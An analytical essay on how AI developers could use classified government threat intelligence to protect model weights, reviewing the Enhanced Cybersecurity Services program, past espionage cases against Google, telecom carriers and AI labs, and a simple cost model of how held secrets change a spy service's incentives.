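
Suppose an AI company runs a model with two terabytes of weights on 400 servers. An agency learns from a secret source that a foreign service plans to copy the weights slowly, hiding them in the servers' ordinary traffic. The company's head of security, who has a clearance, reads the agency's report and tells the network team to cap outgoing traffic from the servers at 25 megabytes per second, but not why. The model's replies to customers already use about 20 megabytes per second.

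The team could reasonably apply this in several ways. The table shows how long the theft would take if the thief could use the whole allowance.

| How the team applies the cap | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 25 megabytes per second for all the servers together | 22 hours |
| 25 megabytes per second for each server | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 200 megabytes per second in total, after the product begins sending images | Under 3 hours |

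The second reading follows the instruction exactly. The third is what a helpful engineer might do when customers complain about slow pictures. Even the first is poor protection, because a thief who used only the five spare megabytes per second would finish in less than five days without disturbing any customers. The head of security has made a mistake like the Army's, because the people who could work out how long a theft would take don't know that they need to.

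Suppose the head of security says instead that copying the weights out over the network should take at least 30 days, to leave time to notice. This requirement reveals nothing about the source, since any AI company might want the same. The engineers divide two terabytes by 30 days and get a limit of about 0.77 megabytes per second. The replies alone use 26 times that, so a simple cap can't work.

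The engineers might send the replies through a separate machine that checks them, and limit all other traffic to 0.5 megabytes per second. If the checks limited a thief to hiding stolen data in 1% of the reply traffic, the replies would add 0.2 megabytes per second, and the theft would take 33 days. The engineers could test the design by trying to smuggle out a dummy file. When the product began sending images, they would know to repeat the calculation, because images can hide more data than text can.

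The full secret might still matter if the agency also knows that the foreign service can take control of the brand of network switch that enforces the limit. The dummy file wouldn't reveal this, because the engineers don't have the spies' method. A cleared reviewer could ask for a second limit on another manufacturer's equipment, but the engineers might then guess what was wrong with the first. If the agency forbade even that request, the limit would pass every test the company's engineers could run but wouldn't stop the thief.

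## Enhanced Cybersecurity Services: secret threat data run by cleared providers

If a security control depends on secret information, a company can pay an outside provider to run it instead of explaining the secret to its own engineers. The US government tried this approach with Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS), a voluntary program that gave classified threat data to a few cleared network companies. Those companies used the data to filter traffic for customers, who never saw the data and didn't need clearances.

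The program grew out of a 2011 Pentagon pilot. EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, a privacy group's account of its public records lawsuits, describes how AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink used patterns supplied by the NSA to filter the traffic of 15 defense contractors. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over dealings with the network companies in 2012. In February 2013 President Obama directed DHS to extend the service to all 16 sectors the government considers critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and information technology.

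### From an indicator to a blocked message

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2013) explains how the data moved. The data began as indicators, which are details that help identify an attack, such as a network address, a website's domain name, an email header or a feature of a malicious file. An indicator's classification depended on its source, so an ordinary-looking domain name could be secret because of how an agency had found it.

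DHS analysts checked each indicator, removed personal information they didn't need, tested the indicator for false alarms and sent it to the providers over a secure channel. The providers' cleared staff turned it into a signature, which is computer code that looks for a match in customers' traffic.

Providers initially offered two services. In email filtering, they scanned messages before delivery and quarantined dangerous ones. In "sinkholing", when malicious software on a customer's computer looked up a hostile domain, the provider answered with the address of a safe server, so the software couldn't reach the people controlling it. A third service, netflow analysis, followed in 2016. It examined records of which machines had exchanged data, when and how much. HSToday notes that it could raise an alert but couldn't block anything automatically.

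A large company could also receive the indicators directly and use them on its own network, but it had to meet the same security requirements as a provider, including clearances and an accredited system. An AI developer that chose this option would take on most of the burdens it could avoid by buying the service.

### What the customer could learn

When a signature matched, the provider notified the customer as their contract and "any applicable security requirements" allowed. DHS's assessment doesn't list what providers had to withhold, but how each service works suggests what a customer could find out.

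Email filtering could tell the customer very little. The provider might report that it had stopped a message to a certain employee at 10:14 without saying why. If the employee had been expecting an invoice, the customer would struggle to judge whether the filter had made a mistake.

Sinkholing revealed more to the customer, because the infected computer had looked up the hostile domain by name and the customer might find that name in its own logs, next to the safe server's address. Netflow alerts had to identify at least the affected machine for the customer to act on them. The customer's engineers could then probably work out which outside address had triggered the alert.

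The customer wouldn't learn from any of this who the attacker was, what they wanted or how the government knew about them. An AI company that found one infected laptop could clean it but couldn't tell whether the intruder was after its model weights or its payroll.

The government also learned little about individual customers. With a customer's permission, a provider could tell DHS when a match had occurred, which indicator had matched and which sector the customer belonged to, but not the customer's name. This protected privacy, but an agency that recognized a serious attack couldn't tell from the report which company to call.

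Blocking can also reveal secrets to an attacker. A foreign intelligence service could buy the protection through an American front company, look up its own domains and see which ones led to the safe server. It would then know which domains the government had discovered. An agency worried about this might keep its most sensitive indicators out of the program, even though customers might need those most.

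### The inspector general's review

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found that the program was growing slowly. It had 40 customers by May 2014. In March, the service reached customers in only three of the 16 sectors (defense, energy and communications). Two providers were operating, and DHS hadn't added any since it took charge of the program in February 2013.

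Another 22 organizations had signed agreements to become providers or to use the data on their own networks, but most lacked the necessary security capabilities. Approval could take eight months, partly because the data could be as sensitive as Top Secret SCI. DHS also had too few experts to assess many applicants at once. If each assessment took the full eight months, four teams each handling one applicant at a time would need about four years to assess all 22.

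The program also had trouble finding customers. DHS relied on the providers to sell the service, while the providers wanted DHS to do more to promote it. The inspector general warned that without new customers, providers might have no financial reason to take part. The two providers had 40 customers between them, an average of 20 each. If a provider with 20 customers spent $2 million a year on cleared staff and secure systems, it would have to charge each customer $100,000 a year to break even.

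Five of the first 17 defense companies had already withdrawn, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber pilot dropout rate signals trouble ahead* (2012). A Pentagon spokesman said they had moved their resources to "other corporate priorities", while Nextgov suggested that taking part was too onerous. These companies were used to working with the military, so unfamiliarity with government secrecy rules probably wasn't the main reason they left.

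DHS accepted the inspector general's recommendations. It brought in more security experts, planned a campaign to reach customers, and installed a system for managing classified indicators, which analysts had been sorting by hand.

### Later changes

In 2015 DHS opened the program to all US organizations, whether or not they ran critical infrastructure. By January 2016 it had authorized AT&T, CenturyLink, Lockheed Martin and Verizon as providers, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) lists three: AT&T, Lumen (CenturyLink's new name) and Viasat. That was only one more than the program had at the time of the critical review seven years earlier.

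It is unclear whether ECS still operates. CISA has moved its ECS page to an archive of material that may be out of date, but Lumen's undated *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* page still advertises the service. CISA (2025) describes newer commercial security services for critical infrastructure, which Congress ordered in fiscal 2023, but doesn't make clear whether they replace ECS.

### How much the secrets added

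The best figure for the value of the secret data comes from the original pilot. ExecutiveGov, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity and that only two of them (about 4%) came from NSA data the companies didn't already have. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly range from under 1% to about 13%.

Officials sounded more enthusiastic. Miles, in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, quotes William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, as saying midway through the pilot that it had produced "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen". Both accounts could be right about the new data, because a signature produces no detections until someone uses the matching address or file. But Lynn also said the pilot had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, which is hard to reconcile with 52 detections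 unless the two counts used different definitions or periods.

According to the 2014 review, one provider told the inspector general that most of the indicators it received were unclassified and available elsewhere, and that some were redundant. This was only one provider's opinion, but DHS couldn't easily refute it because its response team had no way to check whether an indicator was unique to the program.

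The number of detections also doesn't show whether the secret threat data was worth having, because the published figures don't show how serious the two extra cases were. Stopping a foreign service from stealing a new weapon design, for example, could have justified the whole pilot. A study by Carnegie Mellon University and the Pentagon found that the approach could help companies with less advanced defenses, according to ExecutiveGov. A small AI startup might therefore gain more from it than a leading developer with a large security team, although foreign spies would probably be more interested in the leading developer.

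All of this evidence is more than ten years old. Commercial threat intelligence has since improved, which would reduce the advantage of secret data, but the government may also have better secrets to share.

### What would carry over to AI developers

This arrangement suits threats that a machine can recognize in network traffic. A provider could block an email to an AI researcher from an address that an agency has secretly identified as a threat, or stop an infected laptop from contacting a known hostile domain. But a thief could avoid the filter by sending stolen weights to a newly rented server that no agency has linked to spies.

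The service's protection also depends on how quickly providers receive new indicators. In 2014 DHS sent them 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. On that schedule, a thief who needed 22 hours to copy a model's weights could start and finish between two deliveries. CISA's *Detection and Prevention* later described the service as "near real-time", but that may refer to how quickly providers checked traffic, not how quickly new indicators arrived.

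Telephone companies may also be the wrong providers. Many developers keep their weights in rented data centers, where the cloud company can see traffic that never reaches a telephone carrier. A cleared team at the cloud company could check traffic against the secret threat data much closer to the weights. However, several cloud companies also build AI models, so a developer might be giving a competitor a detailed view of its network.

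The table compares a cleared provider's filter with a shared center where cleared people read the intelligence themselves.

| Threat to an AI developer | Provider's filter | Shared center |
|---|---|---|
| Email from a known hostile address | Can block it | Can supply the address |
| Weights sent to a known hostile server | Can block or report the connection | Can warn about related methods |
| Foreign service recruiting an employee | Little help | Can warn the company's cleared staff |
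| Tampered chips or network switches | Little help unless they contact a known address | Can say which equipment to inspect |
| Weak design for storing weights | No help | Can suggest safer requirements |

A filter could also worry a developer's customers. Nextgov's *DHS-Supported Scans of Private Networks Prompt Suspicions of Domestic Surveillance* (2016) reports that civil liberties groups thought ECS could expand surveillance of Americans. DHS said the government didn't monitor private networks through the program. A law firm that sends confidential questions to an AI model might still object to a government-approved contractor examining its traffic, even if the contractor could see only the timing and volume.

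Using a few providers reduces the number of places that hold the secrets, but it puts many more secrets in each. At the 2014 rate, a provider would receive roughly 8,000 to 9,000 indicators a year. A spy who stole the collection could learn which hostile addresses and files the government knew about, and attackers could then switch to new ones. That would weaken protection for every customer, including those whose networks the spy had never entered.

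### A center for people instead of indicators

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, an article in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center where cleared staff from several organizations would work together. Hersman calls the government's handling of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along. Hersman argues that the next emergency may involve biology, where the government and industry have no established way to share information about threats.

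ECS can't handle biological threats, for example. A report that a foreign laboratory wants help with one step in making a dangerous virus may contain no address or file to block. Someone who knows both the intelligence and the AI model would have to work out whether the model could help with that step and what the developer should change.

Suppose six developers want classified threat reports. If each had five cleared employees and a $1 million reading room, they would need 30 people and $6 million for rooms. If each sent two people to a shared center instead, they would need 12 people and perhaps one larger room. The center could also handle most of the administrative work and negotiate one unclassified version of a warning for all six.

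The savings would be smaller for a developer that also serves classified customers, because it would still need cleared engineers to serve them. The 12 people at the center would also need clearances, and each company would have to manage without two employees who understood its systems well. If a company sent people who knew its systems less well, they might not recognize which reports mattered to it.

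Rivalry could also limit what the center learned. An employee might not want to describe a weakness in their company's network in front of people from five competitors. Government staff could discuss each company's problems separately, but they would then need to understand six networks.

A shared center would also need reliable government support. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA's proposed 2027 budget would cut about $29 million from two programs for cooperation and data sharing, though the agency expected to recover the money through more efficient contracts. Another agency could run the center, but it would need enough people to clear the companies' staff and prepare warnings. DHS couldn't assess ECS applicants quickly.

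Even if the center were well staffed, each developer would still have to turn the center's advice into working controls. For example, the center might have a secret list of network switches that a foreign service can break into. Each company could send the center an unclassified inventory of its equipment, and cleared staff could check it against the list. The companies would not have to handle the list, but the center would have to protect six detailed inventories that would be useful to a thief. If the center told one company to replace 400 switches, that company's engineers would still have to choose replacements without knowing what was wrong with the old ones.

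## Do government secrets draw more spies? Google, the telephone carriers and AI companies

A company that takes in government secrets gives foreign spies another reason to break in, but this matters little if they would have tried anyway. Hackers have reached government secrets at American companies in at least two large cases, one at Google in 2009 and one at telephone carriers that became public in 2024. These companies also held much else worth stealing.

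### Google's surveillance orders

Google detected intruders on its corporate network in mid-December 2009. In a statement the following month, *A new approach to China*, the company traced the attack to China and said a primary goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It believed the intruders had failed. By March 2010 Google counted more than twenty other US companies among the victims.

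Three years later, current and former officials gave the *Washington Post* a different account, which The Japan Times (2013) also carried. They said the intruders had reached a database holding years of information on people under US surveillance, apparently to find out which Chinese agents American investigators were watching. According to iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*, the data included orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the messages of suspected foreign agents. Such orders are normally classified, and Google held them because it had to carry them out, whether or not it wanted classified business.

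People who know they are under investigation can destroy information, according to an official quoted in Hot Air's *Chinese hackers who breached Google accessed sensitive data on U.S. surveillance targets* (2013), a repost of the *Post*'s story. They could presumably also leave the country, or keep sending emails to mislead whoever was reading them.

It is harder to say whether the intruders came for the database. *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) relies on former officials and treats the orders as the aim. But the *Post*'s sources were anonymous, and it was unclear how much the intruders had learned. A Microsoft executive's remarks seemed to support the officials, though he later said he hadn't been citing any company finding about motive. Most of the twenty-odd other victims also can't have held a similar database. The hackers would probably have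 attacked Google even without the database, but if the officials are right, they looked for it once they were inside.

An AI developer could end up in Google's position even if none of its employees has a security clearance. People tell chatbots a great deal that interests investigators, who can get court orders for the conversations. From those orders, a developer with hundreds of millions of users will gradually build a list of users the government suspects.

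### Wiretaps at the telephone carriers

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that US officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The agencies said the hackers stole records of customers' calls, got into the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. By the end of the year, the White House put the number of affected carriers at nine.

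A 1994 law requires American carriers to be able to tap their customers' lines, so they keep wiretapping systems and records of whose lines they are tapping. Most wiretap orders come from criminal cases and are sealed but not classified, while others come from the secret court that handles foreign intelligence. A Chinese agent would want to know about either kind. An FBI official declined to say whether the hackers had seen any classified material.

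The public evidence suggests that the wiretap data was a bonus or, at most, one of several aims. Call records and politicians' conversations would have been reason enough for the operation. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached about 200 American companies and 80 countries, and most of those victims can't have held US wiretap orders. Knowing which systems the hackers searched first would help, but officials haven't published that.

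The case is also relevant to the idea of leaving secrets with a few cleared providers. News reports have named AT&T, Lumen and Viasat, the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services providers in 2021, as victims of Salt Typhoon. No one has publicly reported that the hackers reached the program's secret threat data.

### The files on people with clearances

The government collects private information about people who apply for security clearances. MPR News' *Chinese hackers hit US personnel networks* (2014) relays a *New York Times* report that Chinese hackers got into Office of Personnel Management databases in March 2014, looking for the files of tens of thousands of federal employees who had applied for top-secret clearances. Officials detected and blocked that attempt, but intruders got in again with a background-check contractor's login. In 2015 the government admitted a far larger theft.

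In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) puts the loss at 22 million records and many fingerprints. Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, points out that applicants' answers about debts and past relationships are what a blackmailer would want to know.

Names missing from the stolen files were useful too. The CIA kept its officers' records elsewhere, and some of those officers worked abroad posing as State Department diplomats. A diplomat who should have had a clearance but didn't appear in the files could therefore be suspected of working for the CIA. According to Ladish's second-hand account, the US had to pull CIA officers out of several posts.

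The thieves must have wanted the files in this case, since the agency had no product to steal. The theft may still affect AI companies, which like to hire people who already have clearances because getting a new one takes so long. Someone who was cleared before the theft and didn't work for the CIA is probably in the stolen files. China may therefore have known about the debts and relatives of some AI companies' security staff before those companies existed.

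A developer that vets its own staff, as the draft SL5 standard proposes, would create a similar collection of files on its own computers, including files on people who will never see a government secret.

### Espionage at AI companies so far

Witnesses told the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026, that AI companies were already major targets for spies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, as saying that if you work for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen well behind because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from it.

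*A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's later testimony to the same committee, names three threats to AI companies: hacking, disloyal insiders and distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the answers of the company's model. All three are ways to obtain the company's own technology. Witnesses at such hearings usually want the government to do more, so their warnings need support from other sources.

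The best-known court case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer. In January a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains.

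MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors said he began taking files while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. The files were Google's own secrets, thousands of pages about the hardware and software it uses to train large models.

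Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The allegations in the OpenAI case are still unproven. On September 30, 2026, the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that a new camera filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television a few days later. The FBI arrested him on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but did not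 give a motive in the complaint. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors opposed releasing Alfozan, a Saudi national, citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also said the Saudi government had booked one-way flights to Riyadh for him and his family, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. But on November 24 Judge Alex Tse granted him $1 million bail. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said.

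Nobody has alleged in either case that government secrets were the target, or that the engineer had access to any. As foreign citizens, Ding and Alfozan couldn't normally have held a clearance. By comparison, the U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles says Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a local company, took trade secrets that included technology developed for the U.S. government to detect nuclear missile launches. Gong transferred more than 3,600 files. He pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 46 months, almost four times Ding's sentence. He was a citizen of both the United States and China, so a rule that admits only U.S. citizens wouldn't have excluded him.

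Two cases at AI companies are too few to show much, and the public record is probably very incomplete. Ladish notes that most of the names on leaked NSA target lists have never appeared in public reports of hacking. If China's operations stay hidden as often, someone could have stolen government secrets from an AI developer without the public learning of it.

The companies' defenses fit the view that spies mainly want their technology, since a company would want all of these defenses even if it had never held a classified document. Constantin relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence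 staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and it says in its stock market filing that it expects more job applicants with false identities.

### How much a secret adds to the prize

This record is some evidence that government secrets make little difference. The most capable states already want AI companies' weights and research, and Ladish guessed in 2024 that some had already stolen weights. But a foreign service can learn from threat intelligence which of its own methods the Americans have discovered, which it can't learn from a model. It can then drop those methods and keep using the ones that still work.

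Ladish thinks the best state hackers can get into almost any target but have to choose carefully, because finding an unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars and using it may lead someone to fix it. It can therefore help to compare the cases by how much more a foreign service would spend on breaking into a company that held secrets.

Let V be the value of a successful break-in to the service, and x the amount it spends. Its chance of success is x/(x + k), where k is the amount that buys an even chance. Its expected gain is then:

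V × x/(x + k) − x

The gain is highest when the service spends √(kV) − k, which gives it a chance of success of 1 − √(k/V). If V is less than k, the service does best by not targeting the company.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that one break-in reaches everything the company has. The value of k is $100 million. A leading developer's weights and research are worth $10 billion to the service, and a small developer's are worth $144 million. The table shows what the service would spend on each company if that company also held one additional type of secret.

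| Secret the company holds | Value to the service | Spending on the leading developer | Spending on the small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $900 million | $20 million |
| Questions from a classified test | $50 million | $902 million | $39 million |
| One government customer's prompts | $200 million | $910 million | $85 million |
| Reports on the service's own methods | $2 billion | $995 million | $363 million |

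Taking part in a classified test barely makes the leading developer more attractive to a spy service, and even the threat reports raise the service's spending on it by only 11%. The developer already faces an operation close to the $1 billion operation that the SL5 draft aims to withstand. But the threat reports multiply spending on the small developer by 18 and raise the service's chance of success from 17% to 78%. A startup that seeks classified threat reports could therefore attract much more capable spies than before.

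The $2 billion figure is the most debatable. It would be right if a service ran 200 operations worth $20 million each and the reports let it save half of them. But a developer would normally receive only the reports its staff need, which might help the service save ten operations instead of a hundred. Those reports would be worth $200 million, the same as the customer's prompts. The amount of secret material a company holds can therefore matter as much as the type.

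The calculation also depends on the weights staying valuable. By one estimate, Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, so weights stolen today might give a Chinese company a few months' advantage. Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. Feith cites a White House statement that foreign groups, mostly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to do this. If the leading developer's technology were worth only $1 billion to the service, threat reports worth $2 billion would more than double spending on the company, from $216 million to $448 million.

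### Secrets that attract a different spy

Accepting government secrets might attract another country's intelligence service to a developer that has prepared for years to resist China. Some states have good hackers but too few AI chips to make much use of stolen weights, and they can download a slightly older AI model for free. If the weights were worth $60 million to such a state, the model predicts that it wouldn't attack. If the developer also held reports on the state's spies that the state valued at $500 million, it would spend about $137 million on an attack and have a 58% chance of success.

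Surveillance orders also attract spies. A government that has no interest in AI research may care very much whether the FBI is reading its agents' chatbot conversations. This most closely matches what officials say happened at Google. A developer can't avoid this risk by staying out of classified work.

A CSIS analysis of partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories warns of the opposite case, in which an attacker who comes for commercial AI technology could also pick up intelligence about "nuclear-adjacent capabilities" from unclassified research systems. As the laboratories become harder to break into, spies have more reason to go after partners with weaker security. Ladish describes the same pattern in the theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, in which Chinese hackers broke into less secure contractors and used them to get into others.

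In the model, one break-in gets everything, which is roughly true of a careless company. If the secrets sit on a separate accredited network, a hacker who reaches the weights still doesn't have the secrets. Suppose it would take $1 billion to have an even chance of breaking into that network. An intelligence service wouldn't attack it for test questions or a single customer's prompts, but it would still spend about $414 million for a 29% chance of getting threat reports worth $2 billion. Separate networks therefore remove most of the added risk from ordinary classified work, but not from a large collection of threat intelligence.

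### Approaching the people instead

Cleared employees work on both sides of that separation, and a foreign intelligence service can look for them. Some list their clearances on their résumés, and the companies' job advertisements describe the posts. Their phones can also expose them, because nobody may take a phone into a secure room. Someone with commercial location data could look for employees whose phones are at a government building every Tuesday morning.

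Foreign intelligence services do approach people because of their access. The Justice Department has charged two Chinese nationals with working as agents of China, and says they tried to recruit members of the US military. According to the FBI's director, the operation left payments for its sources in hidden places, known as dead drops. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, the AI contractor through which Anthropic first reached classified networks. A charge doesn't establish a motive, and Palantir's critics have many reasons to take an interest in its employees.

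Having few cleared employees lowers the chance that an intelligence service will recruit one of them. Suppose a service has a 0.5% chance of recruiting any one employee. If 500 researchers can reach the weights and the service could approach all of them, it would have about a 92% chance of recruiting at least one. With five cleared employees, its chance would be about 2.5%. If stolen clearance files made each approach five times as likely to work, that chance would rise to about 12%.

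The first calculation overstates the service's chances, because somebody would report it long before it had spoken to 500 people. Cleared staff must report suspicious contacts, so they may be riskier to approach than ordinary researchers. But a service might accept a high risk to recruit the head of security, who may know the government's secrets, the company's defenses and which employees are under suspicion.

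### Whether government help makes up for it

Cleared companies get some protection in return. DCSA has counterintelligence staff who brief companies and collect their reports of suspicious contacts. The agency can compare a suspicious email at one company with similar emails at others.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much this help must improve security. The attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of k to V, so it stays the same if the prize and the difficulty of breaking in grow by the same percentage. For the leading developer, $200 million of secrets adds 2% to the prize, and help that makes the company 2% harder to penetrate cancels the effect. The $2 billion of threat reports would require a 20% improvement, which seems possible if the reports are useful. The small developer would have to become 2.4 times as hard to penetrate to offset the $200 million, which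 a few briefings are unlikely to achieve.

However, a company may not need clearances to get useful help. OpenAI itself found the recorder, used its own models to trace the device, and called the FBI, which made an arrest nine days after the discovery. Nothing public suggests that the FBI's help depended on a facility clearance. Google likewise detected and reported Ding's copying. According to The Next Web, the White House has also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

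Cleared status mainly gives a company access to warnings too sensitive for a tearline, the version of an intelligence report written for wider release. One such warning could be more useful than years of briefings. Defense One points out that the White House has told agencies to help protect advanced AI but hasn't set up a counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum technology.

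Feith would make government help depend less on whether a company holds secrets. The government would offer important technology companies threat intelligence, a counterintelligence contact, voluntary security assessments and advice on insider threats. Stronger obligations would apply only to companies that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. For leading AI companies, Feith also wants the government to provide classified threat intelligence and help with vetting. Offering help before secrets seems sensible for small companies because, judging by the model, the secrets are the part most likely to harm them.

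CSIS raises the possibility that government ties could deter spies. An intrusion at a company that works with nuclear laboratories might look like preparation for an attack on nuclear systems, and the US might retaliate more severely. In the model, an intelligence service would leave alone the small developer holding a customer's prompts if it expected retaliation to cost more than $73 million, which is its gain after expenses. For the leading developer, that gain is more than $8 billion, so the expected cost of retaliation would have to be higher still. Fear of retaliation evidently didn't stop China's hackers, who, according to US officials, went after surveillance orders, wiretaps and clearance files, all of which belonged to the government or concerned its investigations. CSIS also warns that misreading a commercial theft as something worse could start a dangerous escalation.

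### Holding less

A developer can reduce the added risk by keeping fewer secrets. The simplest way is for staff to read threat reports at a government site and leave them there, so that a hacker who gets into the company's network can't copy them. If three people each spend half a day a week on this, it takes 78 working days a year, which costs much less than a secure room.

The arrangement works worst in an emergency. If the company notices an intrusion at midnight and wants to compare it with a report from last month, someone has to travel to the government site and get in. The company could instead keep current reports in its own secure room and return older ones to the agency. If it received 20 reports a month and returned each after a month, it would hold 20 at a time, compared with 1,200 if it kept them for five years. The agency would have to store the old reports and find them quickly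 when the company asked, and staff would probably miss some connections between this year's attacks and earlier ones.

For classified tests, the company can let the government run its AI on government computers, as Anthropic did with the nuclear weapons agency. The test questions then stay with the agency, but the company has to put a copy of its weights on computers it doesn't control. For the leading developer in the model, this would not be worthwhile if the government computers were easier to break into than the company's own network, because the weights are worth 200 times as much to a spy as the questions.

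A developer that serves classified customers usually holds little of their data, because prompts should stay on the customer's network. It can still limit what its engineers bring back from that network. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of which agencies used the model, on which days and for how long, to work out when the US was preparing an operation, even if every entry were unclassified. The billing department may need only the monthly total.

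Surveillance orders call for a different approach, because a company has to hold them while it carries them out. Google's database reportedly covered years of orders. A developer could delete the details of an order when it expires, unless the law or a pending case required it to keep them. It could also store active orders away from the network its engineers use, so that stealing an engineer's password wouldn't reveal which users were under investigation. But deleting old orders would make it harder for the company to show later that it gave the government only what the court allowed.

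Private vetting files are easier to shrink. Once the company has decided whether to trust an employee, it could keep the decision and the date and destroy the answers about debts and relationships. But at the next screening, investigators would have no earlier answers to check for changes in the employee's story, which is one of the better ways to catch a liar. An encrypted archive that only two people together can open would preserve those answers, but spies could still try to steal them.

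None of this erases what people remember or hides how a company responds. If several AI companies replace the same lock in the same month, a foreign intelligence service can guess what the report said without stealing it.
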